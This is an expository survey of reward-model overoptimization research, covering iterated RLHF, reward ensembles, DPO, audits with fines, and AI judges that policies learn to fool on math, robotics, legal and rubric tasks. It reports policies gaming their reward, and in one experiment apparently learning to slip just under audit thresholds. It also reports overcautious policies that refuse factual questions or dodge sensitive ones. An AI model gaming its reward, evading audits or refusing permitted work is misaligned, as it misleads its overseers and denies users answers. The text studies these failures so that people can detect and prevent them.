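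Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. Most of the proxy reward models had 70 million parameters. They varied which comparisons the reward model learned from, how old and new reward models were combined, and where the policy started each round.

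After one round, gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence if the policy restarted from the reference policy each time. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and its advantage was clearest between 50 and 200 nats. Part of that advantage comes from having four times as much data. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than those from the first round, so comparisons of the current policy's own output help too.

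The team did not fit the $\log k$ formula, and these runs do not confirm it. The formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended, and that setup did worst. A policy that had overoptimized in the first two rounds never recovered, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. The comparison puts the formula at a disadvantage, though, because each round ran for the full 6,000 steps, while Gao and colleagues had assumed short rounds that would stop before much damage occurred. When the policy restarted from the reference policy, distances did not accumulate across rounds, and the improvement came from a better reward model, which the formula holds fixed.

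Retraining moved the turning point outward and raised the peak in these experiments. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The average scores also overstated the agreement between proxy and gold scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions, they found that the gap widened again at high divergence in every round.

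New human comparisons are slow to collect, so *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates part of the reward model at every training step without new labels. The reward model receives the policy's internal activations as an extra input and trains on pairs of the responses it scored highest and lowest. The method raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and by 6.3% on summaries of Reddit posts. These results were measured at the end of training, so they show better policies but don't locate a turning point. The method also adds no new information about what people prefer, so if the reward model confidently ranks a bad answer above a good one, training on that ranking will strengthen the mistake.

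### Ensembles

Instead of replacing a reward model, a developer can train several and distrust the responses on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the layer that produces the score and the order of the data. They tried three ways of combining the scores. One was the mean. Another was the lowest of the five, which protects the policy as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. The third subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

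$$r(x,y) = \bar{r}(x,y) - c\,\operatorname{Var}_i\left[r_i(x,y)\right]$$

where $r_i$ is the score from member $i$ and $c$ sets the size of the penalty.

Best-of-n produced no overoptimization when it used the ensemble's lowest score or penalized disagreement among members, even with a quarter of the labels wrong. Using the mean score did lead to overoptimization when some labels were wrong, because one member with a very high score can still pull the mean up. For proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and about 75 percent with noisy ones. These gains added to those from larger proxies or more data, and four or five members were enough.

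Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, both cautious methods only reduced it. With a penalty weight of 0.01, they eliminated it without visibly lowering quality, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which did lower quality. Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble's scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimized the mean, but only by about 20 percent when the reward included the disagreement penalty.

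Ensembles raised peak quality and allowed more optimization before quality fell. Quality may still fall with further optimization, since the experiments stopped at 8.4 nats for best-of-n and 3,000 steps for reinforcement learning.

An ensemble can expose only the errors that its members do not share. Suppose each of five reward models overrates a certain kind of bad answer 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it once in 100,000 cases, so the lowest score nearly always reveals the problem. If they all learned the error from the same comparisons, they overrate the answer together, and taking the lowest of their scores works no better than using a single model.

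Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that some errors are specific to one reward model and others are shared. Optimizing against one reward model often failed to raise the score from another trained on the same data. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning on comparisons, and both outperformed individual reward models. Some kinds of reward hacking still persisted in every ensemble because all the members made similar mistakes.

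Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and most later work has looked for ensembles that need less. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one reward model with three scoring layers on a shared body reached about the same gold reward as three full models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which this design resisted reward hacking less well than ensembles whose members each had their own small set of adjustments to a shared model. Sharing more of the model saves compute, but it probably also makes the members' errors more alike.

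Combining reward models with different pretraining doesn't guarantee a better policy either. Wang and colleagues took the lower score of two reward models from different model families, both trained on the same comparisons. The unsupported share of the proxy gain fell from 41 to 22 percent and gold reward rose slightly, so an experimenter who looked only at the gold models would have counted the ensemble as a success. But two AI judges preferred the trained policy to the reference policy in only 61.4 percent of comparisons, down from 66.6 percent with a single reward model, and average answer length grew from 424 to 728 tokens. The drop in preference is uncertain because there were only two training runs.

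### Direct preference optimization

If the policy exploits errors in a reward model, a developer might hope to avoid the problem by not training one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes this possible by reversing the solution to the RLHF objective. Since the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\lambda}$, any policy $\pi$ is the best one for the reward

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

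plus a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy itself to predict the raters' choices, so the policy doubles as the reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues still found that win rates against human-written summaries rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, both for DPO and for two related methods. They trained policies with seven values of $\lambda$. With a loose KL constraint, most runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. Developers can't detect this decline from the usual training statistics. For DPO, a policy's accuracy at predicting raters' choices had almost no relation to the quality of its summaries.

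Part of the cause is that the DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each pair. For example, a prompt might have three possible responses, with the reference policy giving the first two equal probability. One rater prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the second to the first. A policy that gives each of these two responses a probability of 0.5 minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives each of them 0.0005 and puts the remaining 0.999 on the third response, which no rater has seen. When Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with a single comparison, the networks did shift probability to responses outside the data.

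IPO, a related method, was less prone to overoptimization. The DPO loss always improves when the gap between the preferred and the rejected response widens, whereas IPO aims for a fixed gap. The largest IPO policy showed little or no decline. It also stayed closer to the reference policy at the same $\lambda$, so at least part of IPO's advantage may come from moving more slowly along the curve.

The best-known error that DPO exploits is length bias, in which the policy exaggerates the raters' preference for longer answers. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with a correction for length. Win rates still rose and then fell, and the correction may even have made the decline worse. Near the reference policy, the corrected version did worse than the standard one. They also found that length alone best predicted a policy's implied reward when the policy was small or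 its KL limit was tight. This suggests that a policy with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference policy, relies on the simplest feature available.

Wang and colleagues got a similarly poor result from a length penalty in reinforcement learning. Answers shrank to 152 tokens, but the judges preferred the trained policy in only 60.4 percent of comparisons, compared with 66.6 percent without the penalty. When one known bias is penalized, the policy can still exploit every other error in the reward, and a length penalty also discourages answers that need to be long.

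### Audits

The experiments that Wang and colleagues designed around audits let the policy face the gold reward itself from time to time. They borrow their vocabulary from economics, where a firm earns "rent" when it collects income without producing anything of value. Here rent is the normalized proxy reward minus the normalized gold reward:

$$\rho(x,y) = z_p(x,y) - z_g(x,y)$$

Policies and proxies had 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the gold reward was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models.

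After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, before any audits, between 41 and 66 percent of the gain in proxy reward was unsupported. How policies earned this unsupported reward depended on the proxy and could not be predicted from the proxy's accuracy on a test set. The team had matched two proxies, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, so that both predicted preferences with 79.8 percent accuracy. When asked about studies, laws and novels that do not exist, policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97 to 100 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 30 percent for those trained against the Llama proxy. But the Llama-trained policies also left 67 to 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up.

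For the audits, the team took a Qwen policy with the Qwen proxy and checked each training response with probability $p$. Unchecked responses received the proxy reward as usual. A checked response received its gold reward minus a fine for excess rent:

$$z_g - F \cdot \max(0,\; \rho - \tau)$$

Wang and colleagues set the tolerance $\tau$ so that 90 percent of the reference policy's responses would have escaped a fine. They varied $p$ and $F$ but kept their product at 1, so the expected fine was the same whether checks were rare with large fines or frequent with small ones. Because training now used gold reward, they judged the final policies with two AI models from an unrelated family.

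| Checks during training | Share of responses checked | Fine $F$ | Wins against the reference policy | Unsupported share of proxy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | none | 66.6% | 41% |
| Random, without a fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Gold reward for every response | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

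(The last share is negative because gold reward rose more than proxy reward.)

Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones. Across the three rows with random checks and equal expected penalties, each tenfold increase in the frequency of checks raised the win rate by about 4 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare checks with large penalties halved the unsupported share but barely improved the answers. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a few very large penalties dominated the policy updates and made training erratic.

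More frequent checks also put more gold reward into training, which would help even without fines. With 5 percent checks and no fine, the run gained 1.4 points over no checks. Adding the fine raised the gain to 4.3 points, so most of the benefit at that frequency came from the fine. The team did not repeat the no-fine control at 20 percent, where the extra gold reward may matter more.

Targeted checks examined a response whenever the Qwen proxy's score was well above the Llama proxy's. They gave the highest win rate of any partial audit, but were no more efficient per check than random ones. They were also harder to plan for, because the two proxies disagreed more as the policy changed, and the share of responses checked grew from the planned 5 percent to 8.2 percent. Slightly more responses than expected, about 3.7 percent, fell just below the threshold for a check, which may mean the policy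 was learning to avoid checks. The evidence for this is weak, because the interval for the difference from random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, includes zero.

Audits raised the quality the policy reached within 600 steps. It is unclear whether they moved the turning point, because even without them gold reward leveled off and hardly fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and gold reward did fall further in a run with a looser penalty.

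The audits would cost far more if people replaced the gold models. Each run produced about 307,000 responses, so checking 5 percent would take about 15,000 human judgments during training. A rater who undervalued a good answer would also make its rent look high, and the policy would be penalized for an answer that deserved its reward.

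## Experiments on tasks whose answers can be checked

Audits are expensive when people have to supply the gold reward. In mathematics, a program can check every answer at very little cost. It also doesn't share the proxy's errors, as a gold reward model or a hurried rater might, because it only compares the final number with the known answer, however the solution is written. Researchers can therefore withhold the known answer from the reward model, train or select against the learned reward alone, and measure how much of the gain in score comes from more correct answers.

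### Choosing among more solutions

OpenAI saw quality begin to fall on tasks with checkable answers a year before Gao and colleagues published their formulas. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems. They trained a verifier to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, using 100 model-written solutions to each training problem, labeled by whether they reached the known answer. On new problems, the verifier picked the solution it rated most likely to be correct out of $n$.

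With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, the share of problems solved rose until $n = 400$, or 5.0 nats, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the answers of the top-ranked solutions helped. It worked best with the top three to five out of 100 solutions, but with about the top 30 out of 3,200. This fits their explanation, since a wrong solution that scores highly by luck will often have an answer that few others share. The check on answers was also imperfect, because it counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right number through faulty reasoning.

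Best-of-n experiments in 2024 showed the same pattern with weak reward models on MATH, a set of competition problems. A small language model wrote the solutions, and a classifier trained on right and wrong solutions picked the highest-scoring of $n$. Accuracy often rose and then fell as $n$ grew. In a variant, the reward model mostly imitated the weak classifier but favored the worse solution when two were nearly tied. Accuracy had dropped substantially before the weak classifier's scores changed at all.

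Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the fall by comparing the scores of right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers are normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. The highest of $n$ normal draws is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the two maxima are level at $n^{*}$ draws, where

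$$\log n^{*} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^{2}$$

This estimate gives the number of draws at which wrong answers catch up, which is not exactly where accuracy peaks, but it shows how strongly the turning point depends on $\sigma_w$. If the mean scores of correct and wrong answers are one point apart and $\sigma_c = 1$, wrong answers catch up at about 23 draws when $\sigma_w = 1.4$, about 260 when $\sigma_w = 1.3$, and about 270,000 when $\sigma_w = 1.2$, which is too many to be practical. If the spreads are equal, accuracy keeps rising, as expected from the earlier result that independent noise never reverses the gain. Yano and colleagues found that experiments with synthetic data and with scores from real reward models were consistent with this account.

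### Training against a judge that cannot see the answer

Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so these results don't show what a policy learns from such a proxy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies against AI judges that stayed fixed during training. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, they solved 33 and 61 percent of 200 held-out GSM8K problems, respectively. The eight judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the study covered 12 policy-judge pairs.

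Each judge read the problem and the policy's solution but not the reference answer. The reward was the judge's estimated probability that the final answer was correct. Wang used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same problem, and applied no KL penalty. Runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, with 64 answers per step.

A judge's *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Wang measured it on the policy's answers before training. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, with the threshold for acceptance set so that the judge initially accepts 80 percent of right answers. Some judges accept many more wrong answers than others from the beginning, so the study tracks how much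 of the remaining room the policy has used:

$$h = \frac{\mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_0}{1 - \mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

where $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is the rate before training. *Onset* is the first step at which $h$ reaches a threshold, 0.3 or 0.5, for two five-step windows in a row. *Plateau* is the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150. Onset measures how fast the policy learns to fool the judge, and plateau measures how thoroughly.

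| Judge | Policy | AUC | FPR, start → steps 101–150 | Onset ($h \ge 0.3$), in steps | Plateau | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 49.4 | 0.37 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 44.8 | 0.41 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 17.4 | 0.82 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 23.0 | 0.67 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
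| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 17.2 | 0.85 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.36 → 0.78 | 22.5 | 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.45 → 0.91 | 18.7 | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 12.9 | 0.99 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 14.0 | 0.98 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.55 → 0.99 | 18.0 | 0.98 | 0.61 → 0.47 |
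| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.54 → 0.91 | 34.4 | 0.80 | 0.61 → 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.56 → 0.98 | 17.0 | 0.97 | 0.61 → 0.43 |

No pairing of policy and judge gained more than 0.04 in average held-out accuracy at any point in training, which is about what chance alone produces with 200 problems. The judges still accepted more answers as training went on. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 57 percent of the smaller policy's held-out answers at the start and 91 percent by step 150.

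The wrong answers that received high scores were mostly fluently written and contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, the policy correctly worked out that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge gave this answer a score of 0.82. Of 220 such answers, 127 went wrong in planning the solution and 54 in a calculation.

Flat accuracy could also mean that the policies were too small to learn anything in 150 steps. To test this, Wang repeated the training with a reward based on whether the answer was correct. The larger policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose by 0.054 (95 percent interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges were the reason it had not improved before. The smaller policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, and may not have learned much under any reward. This test had only two runs per policy.

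### Exploitation from the start

Gao and colleagues' policies improved before they got worse, but Wang's did not detectably improve, because the judges accepted between 16 and 56 percent of the policies' wrong answers even before any training. The policies could therefore raise their reward by giving more of the wrong answers that the judges accepted.

In 11 of the 12 pairings, the accuracy of the answers that the policy wrote during training rose before it fell. The early rise may only reflect a more consistent policy, because these answers were sampled at random from the policy's distribution. Sampled answers are at first less accurate than those from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and was used for the held-out test. For the larger policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 50 steps raised sampled accuracy by 0.23 but greedy accuracy by only 0.035,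 which is within the noise. Three other pairings showed the same pattern, as did the runs with the checked answer as the reward.

The turning point in most of these pairings is therefore at or near zero. Onset cannot substitute for the turning point, because onset marks when the judge starts to fail badly, not when quality peaks. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy did not fall over 150 steps, so the signal withstood the whole run by the definition of withstandable optimization. A developer who compares signals only by how much optimization they withstand would rate this one highly, even though the policy learned nothing measurable from it.

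Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when a 4-billion-parameter model judged its own GSM8K answers and trained on the verdicts. The share of answers that it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed near 20 percent. (The required answer format kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning.) With exact matching to the known answer as the reward, acceptance did not become inflated. Zhou also shows how far a judge can overstate accuracy:

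$$\text{acceptance rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \mathrm{FPR} \;-\; \text{accuracy} \times \text{share of right answers rejected}$$

The difference between the judge's average score and the policy's true accuracy can never exceed one minus the accuracy. A policy that is usually right produces few wrong answers that the judge could mistakenly accept, so the same judge can seem safe to optimize against when the policy is strong but fail when the policy is weak or the problems are harder.

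Training against a much stronger judge can improve a policy's accuracy. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on competition mathematics against a 27-billion-parameter judge that had no reference answers. Accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent in 100 steps, about the same as the 76.9 percent reached by training on the known answers. Training on random rewards gave only 72.8 percent. The judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of hacking. The company that built the judge ran the study, with only one run per reward, but the result is hard to dismiss because accuracy was checked against known answers.

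The same judge did less well when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right when 17 percent were, and accuracy on the test set rose by 1.9 points. Its AUC in this setting was 0.89, close to that of Wang's best judge. A gain of 1.9 points would be too small to detect on 200 test problems, so the better judges probably produced some small improvements that don't show in Wang's flat curves.

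### Judge quality or the capability gap

How fast and how far a policy exploits a judge might depend on the judge's own quality, or on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Wang measures the capability gap as

$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{AUC}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{policy accuracy}), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

using the values before training. The smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge have a gap of 2.40. The larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge have a gap of 1.49. If the gap set the pace, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long to fool its judge. Instead it reached $h = 0.5$ in about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger policy, and its plateau was twice as high. Another comparison planned in advance gave the same result.

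Across all 12 pairings, plateau also correlated more strongly with judge quality, measured by AUC (rank correlation −0.69, 95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14), than with the gap (−0.30, interval −0.80 to 0.34). The interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so they could be equal.

The explanations are hard to separate because the experiment has only two policies. The gap equals the logit of the AUC plus 0.71 for every pairing with the smaller policy, and minus 0.45 for every pairing with the larger one. Among pairings with the same policy, AUC and gap therefore rank the judges identically. Only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish the explanations, and those policies may differ in other ways. The pairings also share judges, so they provide less information than 12 independent experiments would, and the intervals understate the uncertainty.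 A better test would pair the same judges with policies of many strengths.

A judge's size does not reliably predict its quality across model families. Within each family, the larger judge had a lower plateau, but among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters paired with the smaller policy, the plateau ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge and the Llama judge with a plateau of 0.67 were each about 16 times the size of their policies. The size ratio alone therefore can't explain why one policy improved and the other did not, although the tasks and training settings also differed.

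Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and that judge could solve about as many problems as the policy. The results therefore provide little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policy, as the judge was in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment with debate. Wang also ran a blind test of whether measurements taken before training predict the plateau, but the result was inconclusive.

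### An early fall in legal reasoning

Researchers usually diagnose overoptimization by plotting gold reward against KL divergence and looking for a rise followed by a fall. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, found a fall while KL divergence was still close to zero. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 16 sets of yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy reward for case citations, legal jargon and length. Between training steps 15 and 45, the logged KL divergence grew from 0.00093 to 0.00725 and proxy reward rose, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent.

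The lack of a rise is unsurprising, because this proxy had almost no correlation with correctness. Sahoo and Shenk wrote the proxy by hand, so the result is weak evidence about learned rewards, which usually start with some real information about quality. It does show that a tight KL budget won't protect a developer whose proxy is unrelated to quality.

The divergence may also be larger than it looks, because training software often logs KL per token, whereas most figures in this field are per response. The model's answers averaged about 136 tokens early in training, so 0.00725 nats per token would be about one nat per response. That is still small, but it is a common distance for best-of-n.

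Guessing on yes-or-no questions should give about 50 percent accuracy, so a fall to 33 percent suggests that the model had begun to leave questions unanswered. By the end of training this was clearly the main problem. Accuracy on a larger test of 320 questions fell from 50 to 7 percent, and the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90 to 11 percent. The proxy rewarded length, and responses grew until they hit a limit of 256 tokens. Sahoo and Shenk call the behavior strategic abstention but accept that the limit may have cut off the answers, which the model was instructed to put on the last line. A test with a higher limit would show whether it did.

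Wang had a related problem on GSM8K. The original check required a marker before the final answer, and some policies stopped writing it, so the check marked correct answers as wrong. Even with a more lenient check, 17 of 300 accepted answers labeled wrong were correct. Checking answers avoids the proxy's errors, but training can change the format of the answers enough to make the check itself unreliable.

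### Task success and one failure rise together

A robotics study shows how the diagnostic can miss a failure even when the check works perfectly. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores a robot's actions from camera images and a written instruction. The simulator recorded what actually happened.

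| Reward in training | Change in task success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The success rate improved steadily with no turning point, so tracking it alone would not have revealed that the robot was also opening the wrong drawer almost twice as often. Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real robot, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 percent before training to 24 percent after training with Robometer, but to only 10 percent after training on task completion.

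Robometer's overall accuracy also looked fine, with an AUC of 0.85 for telling successes from failures. But its AUC for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures was 0.54, close to chance. The overall figure didn't reveal this weakness because most failed attempts made no progress and were easy to recognize.

The $e^{r/\lambda}$ reweighting that solves the RLHF objective explains why both outcomes grew. Under it, the probability of an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, becomes

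$$P_\lambda(c) = P_{\mathrm{ref}}(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{r/\lambda} \mid c\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[e^{r/\lambda}\right]}$$

Under weak optimization $\lambda$ is large, and $e^{r/\lambda}$ is close to $1 + r/\lambda$. The fraction is then approximately

$$1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]}{\lambda}$$

An outcome becomes more common when its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if a better outcome scores higher. Before training, Robometer gave successes an average reward of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common with training, and attempts that achieved nothing became less common.

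The three-response example also began this way, and its quality fell only when the exploit began to displace the good answer. Luo and colleagues also saw this later stage in a restricted setup where the policy chose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the arm. In both GRPO runs, wrong-drawer failures came to dominate and task success fell.

Task success can therefore rise before it falls. Counting each kind of failure separately reveals the problem sooner, but only if someone has thought of the failure and defined it. Luo and colleagues could do this because they knew that reward models confuse one object with another. Their fix was to rescore each attempt on images with the other drawers put back in their original positions, which raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

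### Tasks without a checkable answer

Developers need judges mainly for advice, explanations and essays. Evidence from mathematics applies to those tasks only if judges fail on them in a similar way.

Judges may assess some qualities of open-ended work more reliably than they assess mathematical solutions. A judge can easily miss a single slip in the last line of a solution, because it makes the answer wrong but leaves almost everything else intact. Clarity and tone are visible in the text itself, and an answer that looks clearer often is clearer. On open-ended work, a policy could therefore actually improve before it began to exploit the judge, as the policies that summarized Reddit posts did. Mathematics experiments that show no initial rise do not rule this out.

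Open-ended work looks harder in other respects. A judge can solve a mathematics problem independently, and Zhou found that the false-positive rate fell from 72 percent to about 1 percent when the judge had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. This defense needs a single right answer, which a request for advice doesn't have. The ceiling on how far a judge can overstate accuracy is also hard to apply, because advice is rarely just right or wrong.

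The onset and plateau figures are even less likely to carry over. They come from policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters, optimized on grade-school problems against judges that answered yes or no without reasoning first. For open-ended tasks, researchers can't compute a false-positive rate until they decide which answers are wrong, and for that they need the raters and gold models that checkable answers make unnecessary.

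## Feedback from written principles and rubrics

When no program can check an answer, a developer can describe what a good answer should do and have an AI model judge answers against that description. People can read and correct the description, which they can't do with 100,000 separate human choices. But the model can misinterpret it, and in experiments from 2026, policies exploited both the model's mistakes and gaps in the description.

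### How Constitutional AI produces its reward

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. Their "constitution" was 16 short principles that they chose ad hoc for research.

They began with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. When a prompt asked how to get into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. They then told the model to criticize its answer under one of the principles and rewrite it. They repeated this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary prompts. The resulting model was the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

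This policy wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model chose between them using a randomly drawn principle, such as one that begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The team recorded the probability the feedback model gave each response, so near ties were not treated as clear preferences. They combined these AI comparisons with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on the mixture, and optimized the policy against it. This method is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF).

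During reinforcement learning, the preference model scores responses without the constitution as an input, so the principles affect the policy only through the labels used to train that model. As in RLHF, the preference model has to generalize from labeled pairs to unlabeled responses. The starting policy generated the pairs, so they resembled the policy's output early in training but less so later.

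### Overtraining, and two measures of harm

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that too much training made their policies overly harsh toward users who sent harmful prompts. Some policies also added the same reassurance to most of these answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." Anthropic's earlier policies, trained on human labels for harm, had similarly tended to recommend therapy. The team rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and found that using all 16 principles gave a more robust preference model than using one. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent, and policies learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent helped. The team judged most of these remedies by reading samples, and did not report the point at which quality began to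 fall.

To track quality over training, the team had crowdworkers compare 24 snapshots of various models. The crowdworkers made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, which the team converted into Elo scores. At a given level of helpfulness, policies trained with AI feedback were less harmful than policies trained with human feedback.

The harmlessness score of the policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness fell late in training. But the same policy kept getting less harmful according to a model that the team had trained to predict people's harm ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. They applied this model to 256 answers to each of 64 prompts. The two measures probably disagree because the policy had learned to dodge sensitive questions. The older human comparisons had rewarded this, but the crowdworkers judging the policy were told to prefer a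 thoughtful answer over an equally harmless evasion. Whether quality fell in this run therefore depends on what the raters were told to value.

### From principles to rubrics

In the later form, a judge scores each response against a rubric written for that particular prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question, based on a reference answer, and labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The judge can give one overall score after reading the rubric, or decide on each criterion separately. In the second case, the usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

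$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, v_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets it and 0 otherwise. This design needs no preference model, because the judge reads the criteria for every response. But the judge is a learned model too, so its mistakes affect the reward.

A high score can be misleading because the rubric omits something important or contains a bad criterion, because the judge misapplies a criterion, or because combining many verdicts into one number loses information. Suppose a medical rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, one of which covers the dose. Even if the judge applies every criterion correctly, an answer with a dangerous dose loses only a thirtieth of the reward, and it can make up the loss by mentioning one more symptom.

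### Judges that misapply the criteria

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions against either a weak or a strong judge. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92 percent of criteria in both fields.

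Every 25 steps, the team calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. These figures cover only newly credited criteria, so they do not measure how much of the whole reward was false.

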